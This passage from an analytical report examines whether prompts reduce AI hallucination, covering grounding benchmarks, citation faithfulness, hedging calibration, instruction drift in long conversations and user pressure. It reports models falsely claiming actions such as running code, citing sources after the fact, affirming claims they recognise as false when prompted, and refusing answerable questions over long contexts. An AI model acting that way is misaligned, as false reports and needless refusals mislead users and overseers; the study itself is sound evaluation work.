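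The scores look alarming partly because a single unsupported claim fails a reply. Suppose each reply contains 15 claims and each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported. About 74% of replies would then pass, which matches the top score. The bottom score would correspond to a chance of about 92% per claim. Most claims from either model would therefore be supported, though the difference still matters to someone relying on the summary.

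The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 replies, and the chosen judges agreed with people 76% and 72% of the time. People approved about 79% of the replies, so a judge that approved every reply would have agreed with them more often than either. The researchers sensibly chose the judges on a measure that gives more weight to catching unsupported replies, but the published figures imply that the GPT-5 judge rejected 27% of the replies that people accepted. The Gemini judge accepted about half of those that people rejected. On average, the two judges would have passed about 70% of this set, so the published scores may be several points too low.

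Every task in FACTS Grounding includes an instruction to answer only from the supplied document. Models often add other information anyway, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much more they would add without the instruction.

### Does retrieval solve the problem?

There is a good argument that supplying documents prevents most errors, since the documents can contain facts the model never learned. When Wang and colleagues gave models only the correct passage, the models still correctly answered over 99% of the questions they had already got right. Wrong-year passages did almost no harm when the correct passage was also included. On this view, the remaining errors are failures of search, and better search will fix them.

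Better search would help, but evaluations can exaggerate how much retrieval contributes. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, supplying the facts raised F1 by 0.56 to 0.58 under the two strict prompts, partly because those prompts had pushed the score without facts almost to zero. The permissive prompt scored 0.299 without facts. If the models did equally well with the facts under either prompt, the gain from that baseline would have been about 0.3, which is still large but roughly half the gain under the strict prompts.

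Models with a search tool still give wrong answers. On the search part of the FACTS suite, which uses deliberately hard questions, Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy at 83.8% and declined to answer 4.4%, so about 12% of its replies were wrong. GPT-4.1 got about 32% wrong. A model that searches well also may not keep to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 answered 74.8% of the search questions correctly, but only 36.2% of its long answers passed the grounding test. In a small comparison of document tools, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 replies.

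Perfect search wouldn't help if the best available document is wrong. In the MisleadQA runs with a false passage, the models already knew the right answer but abandoned it about three-quarters of the time. An instruction to use only the supplied sources would make this worse if the models obeyed it, because they couldn't use their own knowledge, which could help them catch the error.

An operator could loosen the instruction and let the model overrule a document that looks mistaken. Whether this reduces errors depends on whether the document or the model's memory is wrong more often when they disagree. Suppose that across 1,000 questions, the document is wrong and the model's memory is right in 10 cases, while the reverse is true in 100. A model that always follows the document makes 10 errors. One that overrules it in half of all disagreements makes 55, because it corrects five errors and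 introduces 50.

The loose instruction does better only if the model can tell when it is right and the document is wrong. *ClashEval* offers mildly encouraging evidence, since GPT-4 resisted documents more when it was more confident, but this helps only as far as its confidence tracks its accuracy. A safer compromise is to have the model answer from the document and add a note when the content looks wrong. The customer with the misprinted policy would then read "300 days, according to the policy, though this is unusually long", and could ask the shop. A misprint of "20 days" would look normal, so the model would not add a note. The operator has to correct errors like that on the page itself, and Meilisearch advises that improving the documents is often the most effective fix.

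## Whether citations, hedges and labels match the evidence

Many operators who restrict an assistant to supplied documents also tell it to cite them, so that customers can check the answers. But a model can write citations, hedges such as "probably", and remarks such as "I checked the manual" without having the support they imply. Researchers have measured the gap between implied and actual support fairly well for citations and less well for hedges, while the evidence on claims of checking is patchy.

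### Scoring a cited answer

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited sources fully support.

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant can cite two pages. Page 1 is the policy: "Return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. Include the receipt." Page 2 is a help page with the same 30-day limit and an instruction to use the label that came with the order. A customer asks how returns work, and the assistant replies in five sentences.

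| Sentence | Cites | Support on the cited page |
|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days to return the shoes. | 1 and 2 | Full, on both |
| They must be unworn. | 1 | Full |
| Include the receipt and the original box. | 1 | The receipt only |
| Use the label that came with your order. | 2 | Full |
| Refunds take 5 to 10 business days. | Nothing | None |

Four of the five citations support their sentences, so precision is 80%. Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. A scorer who accepted partial support would put precision at 100%, though the customer would still be looking for a box that the shop doesn't require. Redundant citations also raise precision. The second citation in the first sentence supports nothing new, but if that sentence cited only page 1, precision would fall to 75%.

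Now suppose the system prompt requires a citation after every sentence. Only the last sentence breaks this rule, and the model can fix that by adding "[1]" after it. This raises adherence from 80% to 100%, but lowers precision to 67% and leaves recall at 60%. The citation makes the refund time look like part of the policy, although it has no more support than before.

A rule about labels can fail in the same way. If the prompt requires the label "inference" before anything the documents don't state, the assistant can write "Inference: refunds take 5 to 10 business days". The label is useful because it shows the customer that the policy doesn't contain the figure. But the figure is a guess, because nothing in the policy implies it.

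### Audits of cited answers

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research assistants in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and had GPT-5 judge whether each source the assistant listed supported each statement. This section refers to their "citation accuracy" as precision. They also counted the relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, whether or not the answer cited those sources.

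| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

YouChat's row shows why one measure isn't enough. Most of its citations were good, yet three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any of its sources. A user who spot-checked a few citations would probably overrate the whole answer.

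The table's figures are rough. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones. About 15% of web addresses failed to load, sometimes because of a paywall, so statements citing those pages could have been counted as unsupported. The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the table does. GPT-5 deep research is the best evidence here that citations can be mostly sound, but three of its other scores are exactly 87.5%, and its rate of unsupported statements is exactly 12.5%, the remainder. That is an odd coincidence over 303 questions, and I would want another test before relying on that row.

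Other tests support the same conclusion, though their numbers differ. On *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), where systems write up related research, OpenAI's DeepResearch, probably an earlier version, scored at most 50% for citation precision. The best system, a search agent built on Claude, reached 70%. On *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini's research tool averaged about 111 "effective citations" per report, far more than any other system, but Perplexity's was more accurate. All these scores may also change if the questions are repeated. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), earlier work on citation quality didn't examine whether a system cites the same sources each time.

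A statement without a citation can still be correct. On *ReportBench* (2025), 92% of Gemini Deep Research's uncited statements were accurate, while 73% of its cited statements matched their sources. These figures measure different things, because a cited statement can be true without matching its source. But a reader who discarded the uncited statements would have lost a lot of correct information.

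None of these audits compared the same system with and without an instruction to cite, and the companies' full prompts are mostly unknown, so the audits show how good the citations were but not how much any instruction contributed.

### Did the model use the page it cites?

A correct citation can still misrepresent where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If it answers from memory and then finds a document that supports the answer, the citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer. The paper calls this post-rationalization. A citation is faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced the model to make it.

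A customer checking one fact may not mind if the model answers from memory and cites a page that confirms the answer. It should matter to the operator, because the model may keep giving the old return period after the shop changes its policy, while citing the new policy.

The paper tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The researchers took a short phrase from one of the model's cited answers, added it to a different passage, and asked the question again. If the model chose citations for their meaning, the added phrase shouldn't have led it to cite that passage. The model cited the passage 12% of the time when it was random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but the model had previously ignored it.

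Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their anti-speculation prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages fell short. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

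The citation moved to the planted phrase for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The three Wikipedia sets combined give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight than to the "roughly one in seven" that Khan and Bhuyan report.

They also call these citations unfaithful, which the test doesn't establish. It shows only that bait could change the model's citation of the Ledger article, and the original citation may still have been faithful. The bait also came close to making the claim, since it mentioned the Joker and ended with "Heath Ledger plays the". On the other hand, a citation that didn't change could still be a post-rationalization, because the real source usually shares more words with the answer than the bait does. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than one in eight.

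The most useful result for operators is that a model can follow a citation rule perfectly and still cite the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan discarded every answer in which any sentence broke the one-citation rule, and some citations in the remaining answers still moved to a passage that didn't answer the question. The rule may even encourage this. According to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a model that answers from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out, but a rule requiring a numbered source after every sentence allows neither. The model can still say "I don't know", but if it answers from memory, it has to cite some passage.

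Raw rates in such tests need to be compared with a control that has no planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan also planted phrases in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When they counted any later citation of the passage, the model cited it 79% to 90% of the time. With no phrase planted, the rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the model cited. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting the phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. They didn't retest Command R+, and the two studies differ in model, phrases and scoring, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 57% and 14% is due to the models.

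Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. This is unsurprising, because the rewards didn't depend on the citations.

### Hedges compared with repeated answers

To judge a hedge, researchers need some estimate of how sure the model was. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, put each question to a model another 20 times and measured how consistent the new answers were with the first. By this method, the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would indicate low confidence. Another model rated how decisive the wording sounded, from 0 to 1. Each claim then scored

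1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model's answer gives 1961 as a novelist's birth year, and 12 of the 20 new answers agree while the other eight contradict it. The model's confidence is then 0.6. A flat statement of the year has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6. "Probably born in 1961" scores 0.9 if its decisiveness is 0.7.

A model can be consistently wrong, however. If it learned a popular myth firmly in training, it will repeat the myth all 20 times, and on this measure it should do so without a hedge. A perfect score would mean that the wording matched the model's own uncertainty, but the answers could still be wrong.

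Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over ten equally weighted bands of confidence, so that a model that is usually sure can't do well just by sounding sure. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5. With no instruction about uncertainty, the averages for 16 models ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many answers contained no hedges. With the best simple prompt for each dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The exact wording of those prompts made little difference.

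The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that described the model as good at sensing its own certainty and gave examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, and human annotators preferred the new answers 83% of the time.

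These scores look less impressive next to that of a model that hedges everything equally. If every claim has a decisiveness of 0.5, whatever the model's confidence, the average distance between decisiveness and confidence is 0.25. The model then scores 0.75, as high as GPT-4o-mini with the special prompt. A model that starts out stating everything flatly can therefore gain up to 0.25 just by hedging more, even if a reader can't use its hedges to judge which claims to doubt.

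An experiment in the same paper suggests that this explains part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness but left the examples of hedges, four models kept about half to three-quarters of their improvement. That doesn't prove the hedges were indiscriminate, since the examples may also have helped the models hedge the right claims. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative, and it was weak for most models with the simple prompts.

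*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 on this measure for current leading models, still below the score for hedging everything equally. Training seems to achieve more than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own answers, with hedges added to match how consistent those answers were. A later method, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), raised two 8-billion-parameter models to about 0.82 on a version of the same score. If that version weights confidence levels in the same way, equal hedging can't reach 0.82, so the models' hedges must have tracked their confidence to some degree. Most operators can't retrain the model they use, though, and have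 to rely on prompts.

If "perhaps" from a given model always meant 80% sure, readers could learn to interpret it even if people use the word differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency by calculating the average confidence behind each phrase. For GPT-5, that average was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets, so a reader who had learned what its "probably" meant in one subject could be badly misled in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were only 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence also varied little from phrase to phrase.

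The ranking of the phrases by confidence was more stable across datasets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. But much of this stability came from sentences with no hedge, which the researchers had counted as another phrase. Without them, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it held steady for the small Qwen3-1.7B. So for many models, readers can probably learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but not much from which hedge it uses.

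### The hostile auditor

People easily mistake caution for accuracy, as one popular piece of advice shows. In TechRadar's French-language article *ChatGPT devient nettement plus fiable* ("ChatGPT becomes much more reliable"), Eric Hal Schwartz recommends adding two sentences to factual questions. These sentences tell ChatGPT to act as a hostile AI auditor, treat unsupported details as false by default, and flag every claim that is uncertain, inferred or weakly supported.

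The answers became more cautious. Asked to plan a weekend trip, ChatGPT warned that train times might be out of date and that it hadn't been able to independently confirm a restaurant's opening hours. The article calls the reply clearly more reliable because of these warnings. It estimates that ordinary itineraries were about 80% useful and real but gives no such figure for the audited ones. It also doesn't report any check of whether the flagged details were the wrong ones.

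Suppose an itinerary contains ten details, two of them wrong. The prompt could produce any of these results:

| Details flagged | Errors among flagged details | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The two wrong ones | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| Five, including one wrong one | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All ten | 2 of 10 | None left |
| Two correct ones | 0 of 2 | 2 of 8 |

All four itineraries sound more cautious than the original, and all contain the same two errors. The flags help the traveller decide what to check only in the first. In the second, a flagged detail is no more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one, and in the fourth it is less likely to be wrong. The prompt might also have removed some errors. Someone could find out in an afternoon by checking every detail in a few dozen itineraries written with and without the prompt.

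Some of the article's examples are better than others. When asked about a noisy dishwasher, ChatGPT suggested debris or a loose spray arm as well as a faulty pump, which could save someone from buying a pump they don't need. When asked whether an air purifier was powerful enough for an office, it replied that coverage depends on ceiling height, the state of the filter and air circulation. That is true of every air purifier and doesn't answer the question.

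### Saying "I checked"

The warning about the restaurant also implies that ChatGPT tried to confirm the opening hours. It is unclear from the article whether ChatGPT ran a search. If it didn't, "I haven't checked the opening hours" would have been more accurate.

In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often described actions it hadn't taken. For example, it claimed to have run code on a laptop when it had no tool for running code, and it defended such claims when users questioned them. When a model invents a calculation, it gives the user a false reason to trust the resulting figure, even if the figure is right.

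An operator's instruction to "verify every figure before stating it" is risky if the model can't verify anything, because it can still easily write "verified" after each figure. A tester who searched the replies for that word would record full compliance.

Users may assume that an assistant relied on every source it lists. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found in their audit that YouChat's deep research mode didn't cite 66% of the sources it listed, and GPT-5's web search didn't cite 52%. They argue that such lists give a false impression of validation.

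Prompts may be better at reducing false claims of having checked something than at fixing badly placed hedges. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that prompts encouraging honesty were among the best techniques in tests on models that generate statements they believe to be false. Such prompts can help only where the model has the truth available. It usually does when the claim is about a search, because its input usually includes any search it has just made, along with the results, and contains neither if it made no search.

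Operators can also check an assistant's claims to have searched or calculated something without judging the model's confidence, because their software normally carries out those searches and calculations and can record them. If the assistant writes "I searched our help pages" and the record contains no such search, the claim is false, and the software can remove the sentence or run the search before the customer sees the reply. A recorded search doesn't prove that the model read the results correctly, so someone still has to compare a sample of the answers with the pages.

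## Whether instructions hold in long or contested conversations

In most of the experiments so far, a model answers single questions under a prompt with a few rules. A deployed assistant may have dozens of rules, conversations that go on for an hour, and users who won't accept "I don't know". Researchers have tested whether models follow their instructions under all three conditions, but mainly with rules that a program can check, such as "end every reply with this sentence". A rule against guessing is harder to score, so the results apply to it only partly.

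### Many rules in one prompt

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring certain text under a certain condition. They sent messages that met the conditions. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, did reasonably well with a few rules, but every model's pass rate fell towards zero as rules were added. The test had no contradictory instructions, hostile users or long conversations. The real prompts they collected had 5.1 checkable rules on average, so 20 is a lot but not absurd.

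Newer models can follow far more instructions at once than older ones when each instruction is easy. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68%. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Current models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000.

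Eliav (2026) found much lower limits with a mixture of rules in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Eliav asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules governed structure, such as the exact closing sentence and the number of paragraphs, and the others named words to include or avoid. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

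| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

Much of the gap between the two tests comes from how they were scored. Arize counted the share of rules that a model followed, while Eliav counted the share of essays that followed every rule. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, will follow all 80 in the same essay less than 2% of the time.

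Multiplying the chances of following each rule doesn't fully explain the decline, though. If failures are independent, Sonnet 5's results imply about 99.4% adherence to each rule with 10 rules, but only 96.5% with 40. The average should have risen, because the harder structural rules make up half of the first set and an eighth of the second. Adding rules evidently made the model less likely to follow each one. Independence is a fair assumption here, since in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva tested 14 models with up to 12 constraints on a text and found almost no correlation between failures on different constraints. The models in that test stopped performing reliably beyond five or six constraints.

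Some rules fail much more often than others, which matters to an operator who cares most about preventing guesses. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given a single instruction, succeeded 100% of the time at avoiding commas, 98% at including keywords and 73% at writing a set number of sentences. None of these tests includes a rule against guessing. Such a rule is probably one of the harder ones to follow, because the model has to apply it to every claim and has no particular word to look for.

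The position of the rule may matter too. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models favoured instructions near the start of a list. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, the sentence about guessing comes in the last group of behavioural rules, after more than 3,000 words on other subjects. The finding is only a weak reason to move it, since a list of keywords is quite different from a prose prompt and the models tested are now old. Length alone has also caused failures. In *AGENTIF* (2025), every model's success rate was close to zero once instructions exceeded 6,000 words. The unofficial copy of Claude's prompt that Breunig counted was nearly three times that length.

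Rules can also make answers less accurate. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that accept both images and text. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 52.4 when it had a system message to follow, and every other model lost accuracy too. If an operator adds "don't guess" to a long prompt and then sees fewer right answers, the new sentence may not have caused the whole loss.

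A similar problem affects claims that a prompt works. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that adding Anthropic's published prompts greatly reduced, but didn't eliminate, certain unwanted habits that Claude models had picked up in training. The paper suggests that the detailed rules may have helped, or that extra text in the input may suppress such habits more generally. If the second explanation is right, deleting the relevant rule would leave some of the benefit in place.

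### Early guesses and later answers

Users often leave out details at first and supply them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated this with 15 models and six kinds of task. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received complete instructions in one message. The paper also reports that models that take a wrong turn in a conversation don't recover. *SeDT* (2026) breaks the performance result down into a 16% fall in aptitude, roughly the models' performance on good runs, and a 112% rise in unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs.

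When an assistant goes wrong in a long conversation, the mistake is often a guess. Suppose a shoe shop accepts returns only of unworn shoes within 30 days. A customer asks, "Can I still return the pair I bought last week?" The assistant assumes the shoes are unworn and says yes. Two messages later, the customer mentions having worn them to a wedding. The assistant should now correct itself, but its input includes its earlier "yes", and its next reply may just explain how to pack the box. A scorer who looked only at that reply might find that the policy supports every sentence, and miss the error.

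Training can prevent much of this. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold off answering while information was missing, then answer as if it had received the complete request at once. Its accuracy on piecemeal tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to unreliability. Both accounts give operators a reason to try "ask before assuming". In contrast, Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.7 is to make a reasonable attempt before asking about minor details, which works well only if the model can tell which details are minor.

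Models can also drift from their instructions without making an obvious mistake. The best-known evidence is an older study from 2024, cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that the system prompt loses influence as more text follows it.

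Recent models still drift in long conversations, though some much more than others. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 recent models from ten organisations in long programming sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models stuck less closely to an assigned character as a dialogue went on, but their accuracy on a benchmark of precise, checkable instructions mostly did not change significantly. If rules against speculation behave the same way, a character instruction such as "be a careful assistant" will fade sooner than a precise one such as "if the policy doesn't give the answer, reply with this sentence".

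### When length produces refusals

Long inputs may lead models to decline questions they could answer, rather than to guess. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the five models descriptions of a fictional universe that ran from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. When asked for facts that the text didn't contain, the models invented none in 5,760 attempts. But as the text grew longer, they also declined more of the questions that it did settle. One question gave a star's width as 500,000 kilometres and asked if that was right, when the text gave 412,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to answer such questions at 2,000 tokens, but refused 90% of the time at 128,000. Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000.

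Eliav's experiment found no invented answers, which is hard to reconcile with the study of 35 models in the section on supplied documents, where every model invented answers to at least a tenth of the questions at 200,000 tokens. Some of the difference may be because Eliav's missing facts were made-up names and arbitrary numbers, which give a model little to base a guess on. The experiment also used one long document, and a long chat adds the complication that the model wrote about half of the text.

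### Thirty turns at 98%

Small failure rates add up over a conversation. If a model follows an instruction in 98% of turns and each turn is independent, the chance that it gets through 30 turns without a breach is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. At 95% per turn, the chance falls to 21%. For a 90% chance of a clean conversation, the model would have to follow the instruction in about 99.65% of turns.

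Turns probably aren't independent, for reasons that the studies above suggest. The next table compares some invented patterns.

| Pattern of breaches | Average adherence | Chance of no breach in 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in every turn, independently | 98% | 55% |
| 20% per turn in a tenth of conversations, none in the rest | 98% | 90% |
| 0.25% per turn until the first breach, then 50% | 98% | 93% |
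| 2% in the first turn, rising steadily to 6% in the last | 96% | 29% |

The second row covers conversations on difficult subjects. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models stayed close to their usual assistant persona when discussing code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations resembling therapy or philosophy. An operator whose customers mostly ask routine questions could therefore find that the assistant behaves well in most conversations and badly in a few.

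In the third row, one bad answer leads to others, as Laban and Hayashi's finding would suggest. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) calls this interference from earlier errors "attention pollution". Many conversations have no breach, but those with one have several on average. The last row represents drift and shows why a one-turn test can mislead. A tester who measured 98% on first replies and assumed that rate would hold would predict 55%, nearly twice the true figure.

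Published averages often can't show whether the same conversations keep failing. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of instructions in long conversations, reports the share of successful replies at each turn, averaged across conversations, which can reveal drift. To show whether failures are concentrated in certain conversations, testers would also need to report the share of conversations with no breach.

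The 98% figure can also overstate how well a model follows anti-speculation instructions. A rule about the closing sentence applies to every reply, but a rule against guessing matters only when the model lacks an answer. If that happens in 5 of the 30 turns, and the model never breaks the rule in the other 25, an overall rate of 98% means an average of 0.6 breaches per conversation, all in those five turns. Adherence in the turns where the rule matters is then only 88%.

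### Reminders and fresh starts

In its 2025 prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledges that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations" and says it may add a reminder to the end of the user's message, which Claude should follow if relevant. In the September 2026 prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic keeps the reminder but describes it as helping Claude keep its instructions, with no mention of forgetting. Newer models may forget less, or Anthropic may just have preferred the gentler wording. The prompt doesn't include the reminder's text, so a user can't tell whether it repeats the rule against guessing.

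There is decent evidence that repeating instructions helps. In *ContextEcho*, restating the instruction brought the models back to their original manner. Compaction, in which software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, didn't reliably do so. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* reports a larger effect from storing lasting instructions separately. The system's score for instruction adherence fell from 8.18 to 1.95 without the store. But the system omits turns that seem irrelevant to the current question, so without the store the input may not have included the instruction at all.

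A reminder in the user's message also changes where the instruction appears, and models respond to this differently. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, adherence rose by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and showed no clear change for Sonnet 5. An operator who copies Anthropic's method for another company's model should test it on that model first.

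Slack advises users of Slackbot, the assistant in its workplace messaging app, to start a new conversation after several messages so that earlier replies don't confuse it. Unlike a reminder, this removes the assistant's earlier mistakes from the input. But it also removes everything useful the user has explained, and copying old answers into the new chat may bring the mistakes back.

### Users who press for an answer

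Slack also warns that if Slackbot replies "I don't know" and the user asks it to try again without giving it anything new, Slackbot is "likely to start hallucinating" to produce a satisfying answer. Slack gives no figures, but the warning is notable because the company has good reason to make its product sound reliable.

In the shoe shop, a customer might ask how long a refund takes, learn that the policy doesn't give a time, and write, "You must have some idea." The assistant has no more evidence than before, so any number it now gives is a guess. If the customer instead pastes in an email from the shop that promises a refund within a week, the assistant can reasonably change its answer. A scorer therefore has to check whether the customer supplied new evidence before counting a changed answer as a failure.

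User requests that conflict with the system prompt test whether a model ranks operators above users. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models system prompts and user messages that conflicted over simple formatting. The models didn't reliably follow the system prompt over the user. They also strongly preferred certain kinds of constraint, whether the system prompt or the user asked for them. The study concerned formatting, but a similar preference for giving an answer over withholding one would weaken an instruction not to guess.

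Better models don't necessarily handle conflicts between the system prompt and the user better. Mu and colleagues found o3-mini much stronger than GPT-4o at picking out the relevant rule in a long or distracting conversation, but its advantage was smaller when the rules conflicted with what the user wanted. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the best overall score, at only 36.2%. Among the Qwen3-VL models, adherence when the user's request didn't fit the system message was 19.1% for the smallest and 8.4% for the largest. The paper attributes this to larger models more readily following the user's instructions instead of the system prompt.

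Many users draw out a false claim without asking the model to break a rule. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes HAUNT, a study of such cases in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek more than 40,000 questions about 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. Each model generated true and false statements about a work, judged whether they were true, and then responded to a nudge from the user. One nudge was "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?", asked even about films such as *Good Will Hunting* that have no such scene.

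Claude resisted falsehoods best, ChatGPT and Grok were in the middle, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted them nearly half the time. A follow-up nudge about Hitler increased agreement with the false claim by 28 percent, but RIT doesn't give the starting rate, so it is unclear how many extra false answers that represents. RIT also doesn't name the model versions and notes that the newest version wasn't always the most resistant, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products.

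HAUNT is more useful for its design, because it separates not knowing the answer from giving in to the user. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, says that models can recognise a claim as false and still affirm it when a user persists. Giskard's finding about confident users points to the same weakness. An instruction is more likely to help with this than with a birthday the model never learned. But "follow the operator over the user" is little help, because the user has only asked about a scene. A more useful instruction would tell the model to check that the scene exists before describing it, and HAUNT's questions would be a good test of that wording.

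Replies to a direct request for a guess are harder to score. If the customer asks for "your best guess" and the assistant replies, "The policy doesn't say, but many shops take 5 to 10 days", it has labelled the guess honestly. The reply breaks the instruction "never guess" but follows "don't present guesses as fact". Tests with format rules avoid this problem because a reply can't be both in capitals and in lower case.

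### System prompts that ask for false claims

Closer adherence to system prompts can also make an assistant less truthful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on MASK. This benchmark records the answer a model gives as true, then uses the user's message or the system prompt to pressure the model to contradict it. The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't contradict itself. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

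Anthropic attributes the decline to the model's greater tendency to follow system prompts that steer it towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's reasoning identified these claims as false, but it went along with them because of the prompt and because it considered the response "low-harm".

Earlier results suggest the usual range. *Honesty & Hallucinations* (2026), an unofficial copy of part of the Mythos Preview card, lists honesty rates of 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. On 904 prompts, that would mean about 42 contradictions for Mythos Preview and 88 for Opus 4.6.

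Some of these failures may be fairly innocent. If an operator runs a game with a character who believes in ancient aliens, the model should stay in character, and users will understand why. The risk is greater when users can't see that the operator has asked for a false claim. A shoe shop could tell its assistant to say that sale items are non-returnable, even though the model has information showing that the law in the customer's country gives a right to return them. A model might well class that as low-harm too, although the customer would lose the price of the shoes.

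Anthropic also reports in the same card that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than previous models in its automated audit. Greater obedience could explain both results, though Anthropic doesn't connect them. But on AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right minus wrong) was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error.

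## Audits and incidents in assistants the public uses

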